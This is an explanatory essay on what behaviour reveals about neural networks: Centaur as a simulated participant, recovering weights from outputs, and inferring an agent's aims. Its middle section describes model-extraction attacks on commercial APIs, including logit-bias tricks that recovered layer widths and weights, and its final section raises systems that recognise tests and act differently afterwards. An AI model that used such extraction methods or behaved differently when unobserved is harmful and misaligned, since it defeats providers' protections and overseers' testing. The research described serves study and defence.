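Suppose researchers have tested 50 chemicals on both mice and people, and 40 affected the same organ in both. They might put the chance of a match for the next chemical at about 80%. But if the first 50 were all solvents and the next is an antibody, the earlier results may be a poor guide. A track record is useful only if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and using mice to predict effects in people raises the same problem.

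Researchers who use simulations can also appeal to a track record, as Winsberg pointed out. A weather model that has been right on 95 days out of 100 may be a better guide to tomorrow's weather than an animal test with an 80% success rate is to a new drug's effects. Roush would answer that these are different questions and that meteorologists know more about air than toxicologists know about livers. This is a fair defence of the general claim, but it means that an investigator cannot use the claim to decide which of two actual studies to trust. The investigator has to compare the evidence that each study resembles its target.

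### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Psychologists have begun to use language models in place of human participants, since a model costs less and can answer at any hour. This resembles blackboxing in that nobody has to write down how people make decisions. But the mechanism at work in the study is the model's, not a person's. The results carry over to people only if the model and people form a behavioural kind that is projectible to the question, as humans and Roush's aliens do.

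The best-known attempt to build such a network is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which button the person pressed each time and how many points they won. They trained the model to predict only the person's responses, not the rest of the text.

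Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. They scored each model by the average negative log of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. It predicted people better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

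Other tests used experiments that were not in the training data. One was a familiar learning task with its story changed from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task in which people had chosen between two. The experiment least like the training data used logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
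|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

*Typical probability given to the person's actual choice, calculated from the published scores.*

In these tests, Centaur's input included what the person had done on earlier trials. A model standing in for a participant has to produce every choice itself, which is harder. Suppose people playing two slot machines repeat their last choice 90% of the time, and switch when a machine stops paying. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time. But if it plays by itself, it will choose the same machine every time, so a psychologist can't use it to learn when people switch.

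Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur generate its own choices in three kinds of experiment. In one slot machine task it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. But *Not yet AlphaFold for the mind* (Namazova, Musslick and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicted people's choices well but behaved unlike them on several tasks when it generated its own. Accurate prediction is thus weak evidence that a model can replace a participant.

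### Tests of human limits

People and programs are most likely to differ on tasks that strain human memory or speed. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur such tasks. O'Grady (2025) reported in a *Science* news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. In a test of reaction time, Bowers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

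The digit test is strong evidence that Centaur does not share the human limit on short-term memory. A list of five digits could not have revealed this, because both people and Centaur should recall it correctly, just as both adding boxes can add two-digit numbers. The reaction time is weaker evidence about mechanism, because Centaur produces text and the millisecond was presumably a number it wrote, not a measurement of its speed. The result does show that a researcher cannot simply ask Centaur how long a person would take. Binz and colleagues had instead estimated response times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, and these estimates fitted people's times better than those from Llama or the specialised models.

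In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the original tests were not severe enough, because they did not check whether Centaur reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. They add that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr and colleagues similarly describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it could learn to predict almost any data with regular patterns. Binz partly agreed, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, but that he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories.

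Superhuman memory is a problem for other language models too. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. People slow down at words they do not expect, but the newest models expect many words that human readers do not. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' huge training data, long-term memory of that data and strong short-term memory. They call for models whose memory is more like a human's.

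Ordinary chatbots may also be poor stand-ins, because companies train them to give good answers rather than typical ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used records from 208,021 people to compare models before and after this kind of training. The trained versions were almost always worse at predicting what people did. The effect was small, but in the Qwen models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details barely changed how well it predicted that person. Centaur, by contrast, predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

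### Tests with missing or misleading instructions

If Centaur makes decisions as people do, it should need information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed that information and left only the person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models, which suggests that it relied heavily on patterns such as repeating or alternating. On other tasks, it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

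Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They first deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. They then replaced the instructions with one to output the letter J whenever a certain symbol appeared. The symbol came before every choice, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer J. Finally, they deleted everything except the choices.

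Centaur still predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the misleading instruction, and on two tasks when given only the choices. It did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not replied to questions about the study by publication.

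In the test with the misleading instruction to always press J, the rest of the text still showed a person choosing sensibly between options and not always pressing J. A human reader asked to predict that person's next choice might also ignore the instruction. The test shows that Centaur gives more weight to the record of behaviour than to the instruction, but not whether Centaur understood the instruction.

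A larger study limits how far the shortcut can explain Centaur's success. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101, removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments, and measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained. For a choice between two options, guessing scores ln 2, or 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, its advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so 84% of it remains.

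| What the prompt contained | Average advantage kept |
|---|---|
| The full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices and trial layout, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −12% |
| Choices only, with a minimal instruction | −26% |

Removing the instructions reduced performance only a little, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing what people saw and what they won eliminated almost all of it. Earlier choices alone are therefore not enough on most of these tasks, though they were on some tasks in the earlier studies. The negative scores should be interpreted with some caution, because a model that merely lacked information could guess and score about zero. The strange prompts may therefore have misled these models as well as depriving them of information. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models, not Centaur itself.

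They also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and order should not matter, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. The models had therefore learned something about the structure of these tasks. Oh and Gobet still see the models as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, which shows psychologists where their theories have room to improve, rather than as theories of how people think.

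### Theories discovered on simulated people

A stand-in might still be useful if psychologists test its results on people afterwards. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tried this with Centaur in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of them had helped to develop Centaur, and Strittmatter had co-written the critique with Namazova and Musslick. The team ran a system in which AI agents design experiments to tell two theories apart, collect responses, decide which theory did better and rewrite the other, with Centaur supplying all the responses.

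The task was to choose between two products using up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. One starting theory was that people look at the most reliable rating that differs between the products and ignore the rest. The other was that they count how many ratings favour each product. After 25 rounds, the system had produced two new theories. In the better one, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop at one that shows a relatively large difference. If they don't stop, they add up all the ratings, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

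Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theories against ten human experiments that the system had not used. The better new theory predicted the share of people who would choose each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the starting theories. They argue that, for this to work, Centaur only had to resemble people in the respects on which the competing theories disagreed.

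This is good evidence that a result from Centaur can carry over to people, but Centaur had trained on a simpler version of the task. The participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so some of Centaur's known weaknesses could not affect the result. The result also came from a single run, and the starting theories were so simple that a more flexible theory might easily beat them. The researchers recommend returning to human participants when the theories begin to make similar predictions, or when the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. In their online guide, Centaur's developers similarly recommend describing new tasks in terms of button presses, as most of the training data does.

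The study fits Roush's argument, which does not rule out using simulations to suggest hypotheses. The evidence that the theories were true of people came from the ten human experiments, and even those did not settle how people choose. Working with human participants instead of Centaur, the same system had produced two variants of a theory in which people add up weighted ratings. The variants' typical error was about 13 percentage points, slightly less than that of the theory from Centaur, but they had the advantage of being developed on those ten experiments. Because the errors are so close, the data cannot show whether people sometimes stop at one rating or always add up several.

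### Training recipes and kinds

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that researchers who compare only outputs may treat a system that thinks and one that does not as equivalent. This does no harm for some purposes. If Centaur has matched people on many experiments of a certain type, a psychologist has some reason to use it to choose the most promising design for another experiment of that type. The psychologist has much less reason to trust it on a task that depends on forgetting, and the match alone gives no reason to think that Centaur reaches its answers the way people do.

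Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. This evidence comes from inside the systems. It shows that the network and the brain carry some of the same information, but they may still process it by different steps.

Even generalising from one network to another may be unsafe. A finding about one copy of Centaur should hold for every exact copy that runs with the same settings, but networks that share only a training recipe are less alike. Eight of the models that Oh and Gobet trained on the same human data performed almost equally well on familiar experiments, where they typically gave people's choices a probability of 58% to 60%. On 18 new experiments, the range was 36% to 45%. These networks differed in size and in their original training, but even the ten Pythia models, which shared both,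 needed between one and five attention heads for the same task.

Although neither study set out to test this, their results suggest that networks trained the same way need not share a mechanism. If so, a psychologist who discovered how Centaur chooses between two products could not assume that a second network with the same training would follow the same steps. The inference to people would be weaker still, since people did not learn to choose by predicting text. Binz and colleagues still propose to study Centaur's internal workings and to treat what they find as hypotheses for new experiments on people.

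## How much of a neural network's structure its outputs reveal

Centaur's developers can study its internals because they have the billions of numbers that make up the network. People who use a commercial language model over the internet usually have only its outputs. Under some conditions, outputs are enough to recover these numbers, or at least the size of a layer. It is harder to tell from outputs whether a network has learned the underlying structure of its subject, such as the layout of a city whose routes it predicts.

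### What a bend in a graph reveals

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, adds another number called the *bias*, and applies a fixed function to the total. A *rectified* unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and one rectified unit, whose output it multiplies by a further weight, *v*:

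*y* = *v* × max(0, *wx* + *b*)

The graph of *y* is flat on one side and slopes on the other. It bends where *wx* + *b* is zero, at *x* = −*b*/*w*, so finding the bend gives the ratio of the bias to the input weight. The slope gives the product *vw*, and the side on which the graph is flat gives the sign of *w*.

| *w* | *b* | *v* | Bend at | Slope | Output when *x* is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
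| 2 | −6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | −12 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The first two networks give the same output for every input. Multiplying *w* and *b* by any positive number and dividing *v* by the same number leaves the graph unchanged, so the outputs determine the ratio *b*/*w* but not the separate values of *w*, *b* and *v*. Those values matter to someone who intervenes inside the network. Adding 1 to the unit's activity raises the output by 3 in the first network and by 1.5 in the second.

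### Fefferman's theorem

This rescaling works because the graph of a rectified unit is made of straight lines. Many older networks instead used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Doubling a tanh unit's input weight and bias makes the curve steeper, and changing the output weight cannot undo that.

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that the outputs of a typical tanh network determine almost everything about it. If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights and biases, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. One can reorder the units within a hidden layer, or reverse the sign of every weight and bias that involves a particular hidden unit, because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*).

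Fefferman and Markel outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They let the input, *t*, be a complex number, which may include a multiple of *i*, the square root of −1. A unit in the first layer computes tanh((*wt* + *b*)/2), which becomes infinite whenever *wt* + *b* is an odd multiple of π*i*. If *w* is 2 and *b* is 1, these points lie π apart on a vertical line through −0.5. The spacing gives the size of *w*, and the position of the line then gives the size of *b*. In the second layer, infinitely many such points crowd around each point from the first layer, and in the third layer more points crowd around those. The number of levels of crowding reveals the number of layers, and the arrangement of the points reveals the weights.

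Tanh is so smooth that a network's exact outputs for ordinary inputs determine what its outputs would be for complex inputs, which can't be tested directly. The proof relies on this, so it requires complete and exact knowledge of the outputs. It shows that the weights are identifiable but doesn't show that anyone could recover them in practice.

The theorem also excludes some networks, such as those in which two units in a layer have the same bias and input weights. Only the sum of those units' output weights matters, so weights of 3 and 4 have the same effect as 5 and 2. Fefferman required every weight and bias to be non-zero, the biases within a layer to differ in size, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. Weights chosen at random would meet these conditions with probability one. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal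 Nonlinearities*, point out that the conditions require a connection between every pair of units in neighbouring layers, which practitioners would hardly consider typical.

### Rectified networks of different depths

The outputs of a rectified network may not even reveal how many layers it has. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a simple example. Let ρ(*x*) stand for max(0, *x*). Then for every *x*,

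ρ(1 − ρ(1 − *x*)) = ρ(*x*) − ρ(*x* − 1)

Both sides equal 0 when *x* is negative, *x* when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger. The network on the left has two hidden layers, and the one on the right has one. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the extra layer leaves 1 − *x* unchanged because it is never negative. But Zhang and Bölcskei also describe equivalent networks in which the extra layers do change the signal.

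They found a complete set of rules for converting one such network into another. Apart from some degenerate cases, two rectified networks give the same outputs for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the first can be turned into the second in a finite number of steps using a many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true. Claude Shannon had similarly used ordinary logic to simplify switching circuits, such as the relays that Ashby discussed.

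Outputs reveal more about a network if the tester knows how many layers and units it has. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showed that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the outputs of some networks of that design determine their weights, apart from order and scale. This remains true after small changes to those weights. But the same design can also include networks that have no redundant units and whose weights can still vary in other ways without affecting the outputs. A tester who knows only the design therefore cannot assume that the outputs will determine the weights.

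### How many queries it takes

Fefferman's theorem assumes that the tester knows the output for every possible input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2*q* + 1 inputs are enough for networks built from smooth functions such as tanh, with a known design and *q* weights and biases. For almost any choice of that many inputs, two such networks that agree exactly on those inputs agree on all inputs.

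Observing the hidden layers can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed. Consider a tanh network with 100 inputs and three layers of 100 units, the last of which is the output. It has 30,300 weights and biases, so the theorem requires 60,601 inputs. If the tester can also read every hidden unit, 101 inputs are enough for almost all such networks, because the tester can work out each layer's weights separately by solving linear equations.

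No finite number of tests is enough to establish the structure of a rectified network. Suppose a network outputs zero at every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. Three rectified units could still produce a spike that starts at 0.12, peaks at 0.15 and ends at 0.18, which all eleven tests would miss. Like Moore's counting machine, such a network behaves normally until it receives an input that triggers the unusual output.

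The tester can learn more from the outputs by limiting the hypotheses. If the slope of the output is never more than 1, a spike between two inputs 0.1 apart can be no higher than 0.05. Sarangi and colleagues also proved that, if the weights have a known limit, testing enough random inputs will probably rule out any network whose outputs differ much from the true ones on average. The test could still miss a high, narrow spike, because it barely changes the average difference.

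### Recovering part of a language model

Modern language models combine layers of ordinary units with attention heads. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single attention head from its outputs. In a small version, where each input item is one number, the method needs only two queries. The head multiplies each item by *v* and takes a weighted average of the results, where each item's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of *w* × the item × the last item.

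The tester first enters the single item 1. There is nothing to average, so the output is *v*, say 2. The tester then enters 2 followed by 1. The output is a weighted average of 4 and 2, so if it is 3.5, the first item must have a share of 75% and the second 25%. The ratio of the shares, e^*w*, is therefore 3, and *w* is about 1.1. If each item is a list of *d* numbers, the method needs a number of queries proportional to *d*².

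Multiple attention heads cannot, in general, be identified from their combined outputs. For example, if two heads divide their attention in exactly the same way, the outputs depend only on the sum of their values of *v*. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how to recover multiple heads under additional conditions.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, went further and recovered a complete block, the unit that language models repeat many times. Their largest block had eight attention heads, a layer of 1,024 ordinary units and 1,049,088 weights. They first worked out the combined effect of the heads, then the ordinary units, then each head, and finally adjusted everything together to fit the outputs. At this scale they needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight.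 This is consistent with the limit of 2*q* + 1, because that number is always enough but can be more than necessary, and each of their queries returned 256 numbers.

They recovered only what they call effective weights. An attention head uses two tables of weights to decide where to attend, but these tables affect its outputs only through their product, just as the single rectified unit's slope depended only on *vw*. They then compared the copy's outputs with the original's on new inputs, using four formats for storing numbers.

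| Number format | Largest relative error in the copy's outputs |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0000000000002% |
| 32-bit | 0.00005% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11% |
| 16-bit with fewer digits (BF16) | 0.82% |

This is strong evidence that low precision alone does not protect a network's weights. But Zheng and colleagues built the blocks for the test, knew their design, could enter any list of numbers, and saw the full output. A commercial language model has many blocks in a row, accepts only text, and returns much less information.

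Random noise and rounding limit a tester in different ways. Suppose the outputs of two candidate networks differ by 0.001 on the most informative input, and each output includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The information distance that He and colleagues defined is then 0.001²/(2 × 0.1²), or 0.00005, so a tester needs at least 60,000 queries on average to rule out the wrong network at the 5% level. If the network has no noise but rounds its outputs to one decimal place, repeating a query gives the same output, so the tester has to find an input for which the two networks' outputs round to different numbers.

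In the extreme case, a network returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single unit that is almost always active can stop a tester from recovering the weights of such a network. The tester needs an input that switches the unit off, and such inputs become exponentially harder to find as the number of layers grows.

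### The width of a language model's last layer

Testers can learn something about a commercial model without recovering all of its weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. It calculates each score by multiplying the numbers in its last hidden layer by a set of weights for that token and adding up the results. A model may have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand numbers in that layer, so most of the scores are redundant.

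Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, with activities *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the vocabulary has four words. The score is *h*₁ for "tea", *h*₂ for "milk", *h*₁ + *h*₂ for "water" and 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ for "juice".

| Prompt | Last hidden layer (invisible to the tester) | Tea | Milk | Water | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

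The tester sees four scores for each prompt, but the third row is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two rows. The *rank* of a table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. This table has rank two. The rank cannot exceed the width of the last hidden layer, and it normally equals that width once the tester has tried enough prompts.

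Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. In one version of Pythia, whose last layer has 2,048 units, the drop came after 2,047 directions.

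OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but users could add a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bonus to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, then subtracted it to recover every token's score. They found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. For under $20, they also recovered both models' final-layer weights, up to an unknown mixing of the hidden units. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated it at about 4,096.

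The rank is the number of dimensions the outputs use, which may differ from the number of units. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, but its output scores occupy only 757 dimensions. A company can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small look 1,024 units wide by adding random numbers to its last layer, with weights too small to affect its predictions much. Inferring width from rank therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with the last layer.

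OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to this work. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested what can still be inferred when a service reveals only the probability of the token it has just produced. They used strange prompts that make many different tokens likely and repeated each one until they had probabilities for the same set of tokens under every prompt. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exact for four models. They needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, so the restrictions made the method much less practical.

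Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights, but to do this they had to measure how long a model took to begin its reply. The average error was about 53% for models with at least three billion weights, given an accurate width.

Low rank in a model's outputs can have causes other than a narrow layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tabulated scores for longer continuations as well as for the next token. These tables also had approximately low rank, which does not follow from the width of the last layer. If the rank were exactly low, a much simpler network could produce the same outputs by keeping a short list of numbers and updating it with a linear rule for each token. The low rank is therefore a property of the model's behaviour that models with different mechanisms could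 share.

### Whether a network has learned the map

A *world model* is a representation of the situations that can arise in a domain and of how one leads to another. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops behavioural tests for world models in domains where the true situations and rules are known. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a network's next step was legal, which may reveal little about its world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of situations, although it keeps no record of the board.

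To catch such a program, a tester has to look further ahead. If one column already holds 998 disks, it can take two more but not a third. On an empty board, three disks in that column are legal. The two boards allow the same next move, and only the third disk distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues therefore adapted the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode construction, that two states are the same if they allow the same continuations, and tested two things:

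- *Compression*: after two sequences that lead to the same situation, the network should accept the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: after two sequences that lead to different situations, it should accept the continuations that are legal in one but not the other only where they are legal.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions, it contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

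This is good evidence that a network can give excellent directions on ordinary trips without representing the street plan accurately. The detours show that the errors matter in practice. However, the tests check only which continuations a network accepts, so a network that passed might have either an internal map or a large enough store of routes.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a different test to a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. Such accuracy does not prove that a network uses Newton's law, because Kepler described the shape and timing of orbits before Newton explained them by a force. The researchers trained the network further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around that force, it should have predicted the force correctly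 in new cases. However, the formula that best described its force predictions made no physical sense.

The network evidently did not default to Newton's law when extending the examples. But the test cannot rule out that the network represented the force in some form that the extra training failed to use. The extra training also changes the network's weights, so the test does not measure only the original network's behaviour.

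### When an agent's choices encode a model

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, a tester can extract an accurate model of its environment from the agent's choices. Roger Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in 1970 about any device that controls a system well.

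The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must have at least two possible actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities. For every goal that combines up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's failure rate, which is zero for a perfect agent.

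Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, *p*. The tester asks the agent to press the lever 100 times and to commit, by its first action, to one of two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. If the lever usually works, "more than *k*" is the better choice when *k* is 20, and "at most *k*" is probably better when *k* is 95. A perfect agent switches its choice when *k* is close to 100*p*, so if it switches at about 70, the tester can infer that *p* is about 0.7.

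Richens and colleagues proved that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *p* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 15 percentage points of the truth when *n* is 21, and within 5 points when *n* is 201. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The theorem excludes agents that are competent only at one-step goals. For these agents *n* is 1, and the formula gives no limit on the error. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would choose a lever that works 70% of the time over one that works 40% of the time, and would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%.

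The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem because they planned badly after detours, so they were not competent at every goal. Real agents may fail this condition in the same way, and no finite number of successes can prove that an agent meets it. The theorem also does not show where or how an agent stores its model. A table like Block's, listing the right action for every goal and situation, would satisfy all the conditions, and a tester could extract the same probabilities from it.

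### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) shows how differently two networks can be organised internally when their outputs match. Each network draws a picture by calculating each point's brightness from its coordinates. One, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same design to draw the same skull, using the standard method of making many small corrections to its weights.

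When Kumar and colleagues changed individual weights in the Picbreeder network, they found that some weights controlled recognisable features, such as whether the skull's mouth was open. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. They call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because information that belongs together is split between separate parts, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce such networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as a gap between two kinds of equivalence, since networks that match in every observed output may still respond differently to interventions.

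This result is consistent with Fefferman's theorem, which implies that typical tanh networks with identical outputs have essentially the same weights. The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, while training stops at a close match. A picture with 256 levels of brightness hides any difference smaller than one level, so two networks whose exact outputs differ can still draw skulls that look the same.

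The comparison is good evidence that networks with closely matching outputs can be organised differently. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary training organises large language models, because the networks were tiny and the Picbreeder network had an unusual history, in which people chose which pictures to develop without setting out to make a skull.

### What the tester must assume

Each property that outputs can fix depends on different assumptions.

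| Property | Architecture | Precision | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a typical tanh network, apart from order and sign | Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer | Exact | All possible inputs |
| All outputs of a smooth network with *q* weights and biases | Known design | Exact | 2*q* + 1 |
| Effective weights of one language-model block | Known design, any numbers as input | 16-bit numbers allow a close copy | 0.26 to 0.47 per weight in the largest test |
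| Width of the last hidden layer | Undisguised linear final step | Enough to see a sudden drop | More full lists of scores than the layer has units |
| Probabilities in an agent's environment | Any, if the agent is competent at long goals | Depends on δ and *n* | Choices between many goals |

A tester who recovers all of a network's effective weights no longer has to rely on behavioural tests. The tester can inspect the recovered copy, change its parts and search it for circuits, as He and colleagues did with Pythia. For a small network of known design, outputs can therefore answer many questions that seem to require looking inside. But Méloux and colleagues found that even someone who can see all of a network's weights may find several valid explanations of how it works.

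## Testing for hidden aims in a system that may recognise the test

Someone who has recovered all of a network's weights may still not know what aim its behaviour serves. Two agents with different aims act alike whenever the same action serves both aims. If an agent can also tell when somebody is testing it, it may act differently once the test is over.

### Inferring a reward from conduct

Computer scientists often describe what an agent wants by a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer this function from the agent's behaviour, for example so that a machine can learn what people want by watching them. This is harder because people don't always do what serves them best, since they forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of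 irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which includes all the agent's skills and biases. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, π, which gives the agent's action in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, so any planner and reward function for which p(R) = π fit the evidence.

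Suppose Ann drinks tea every morning, although she could have coffee.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Choose tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

A planner that ignores rewards can be paired with any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. Watching Ann in more situations would not help, because one can construct the same three pairs for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. As in Anderson's argument about mental images, a change in one part of the theory offsets a change in another.

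A robot meant to help Ann would bring her tea if it relied on the first row and take her tea away if it relied on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Simplicity and the reversed reward

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second row, although most people would dismiss it because it makes Ann perfectly incompetent. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes Ann's planner and reward turns it into a program for the opposite planner and the opposite reward, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

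They also argued that the pairs in the table are simpler than any explanation people would find reasonable. A reasonable explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how big they are. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include its size in each case. A planner that just follows the policy can be described without this information.

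Critics object that this argument would also make simplicity useless in physics, since a physicist could suppose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happened afterwards. Defenders reply that physicists mainly want to predict events, and that an observer can likewise predict Ann's breakfast without choosing a row of the table. The robot has to choose a row because the rows give the same predictions of what Ann will do but different accounts of what would be good for her.

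Another objection is that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest one. If Ann's brain really contains goals and a faulty planner, describing them might be shorter than listing what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this, but they call their claim a conjecture. Even if the objection is correct, it does not rule out the reversed pair, which is at most two minus signs longer than the original.

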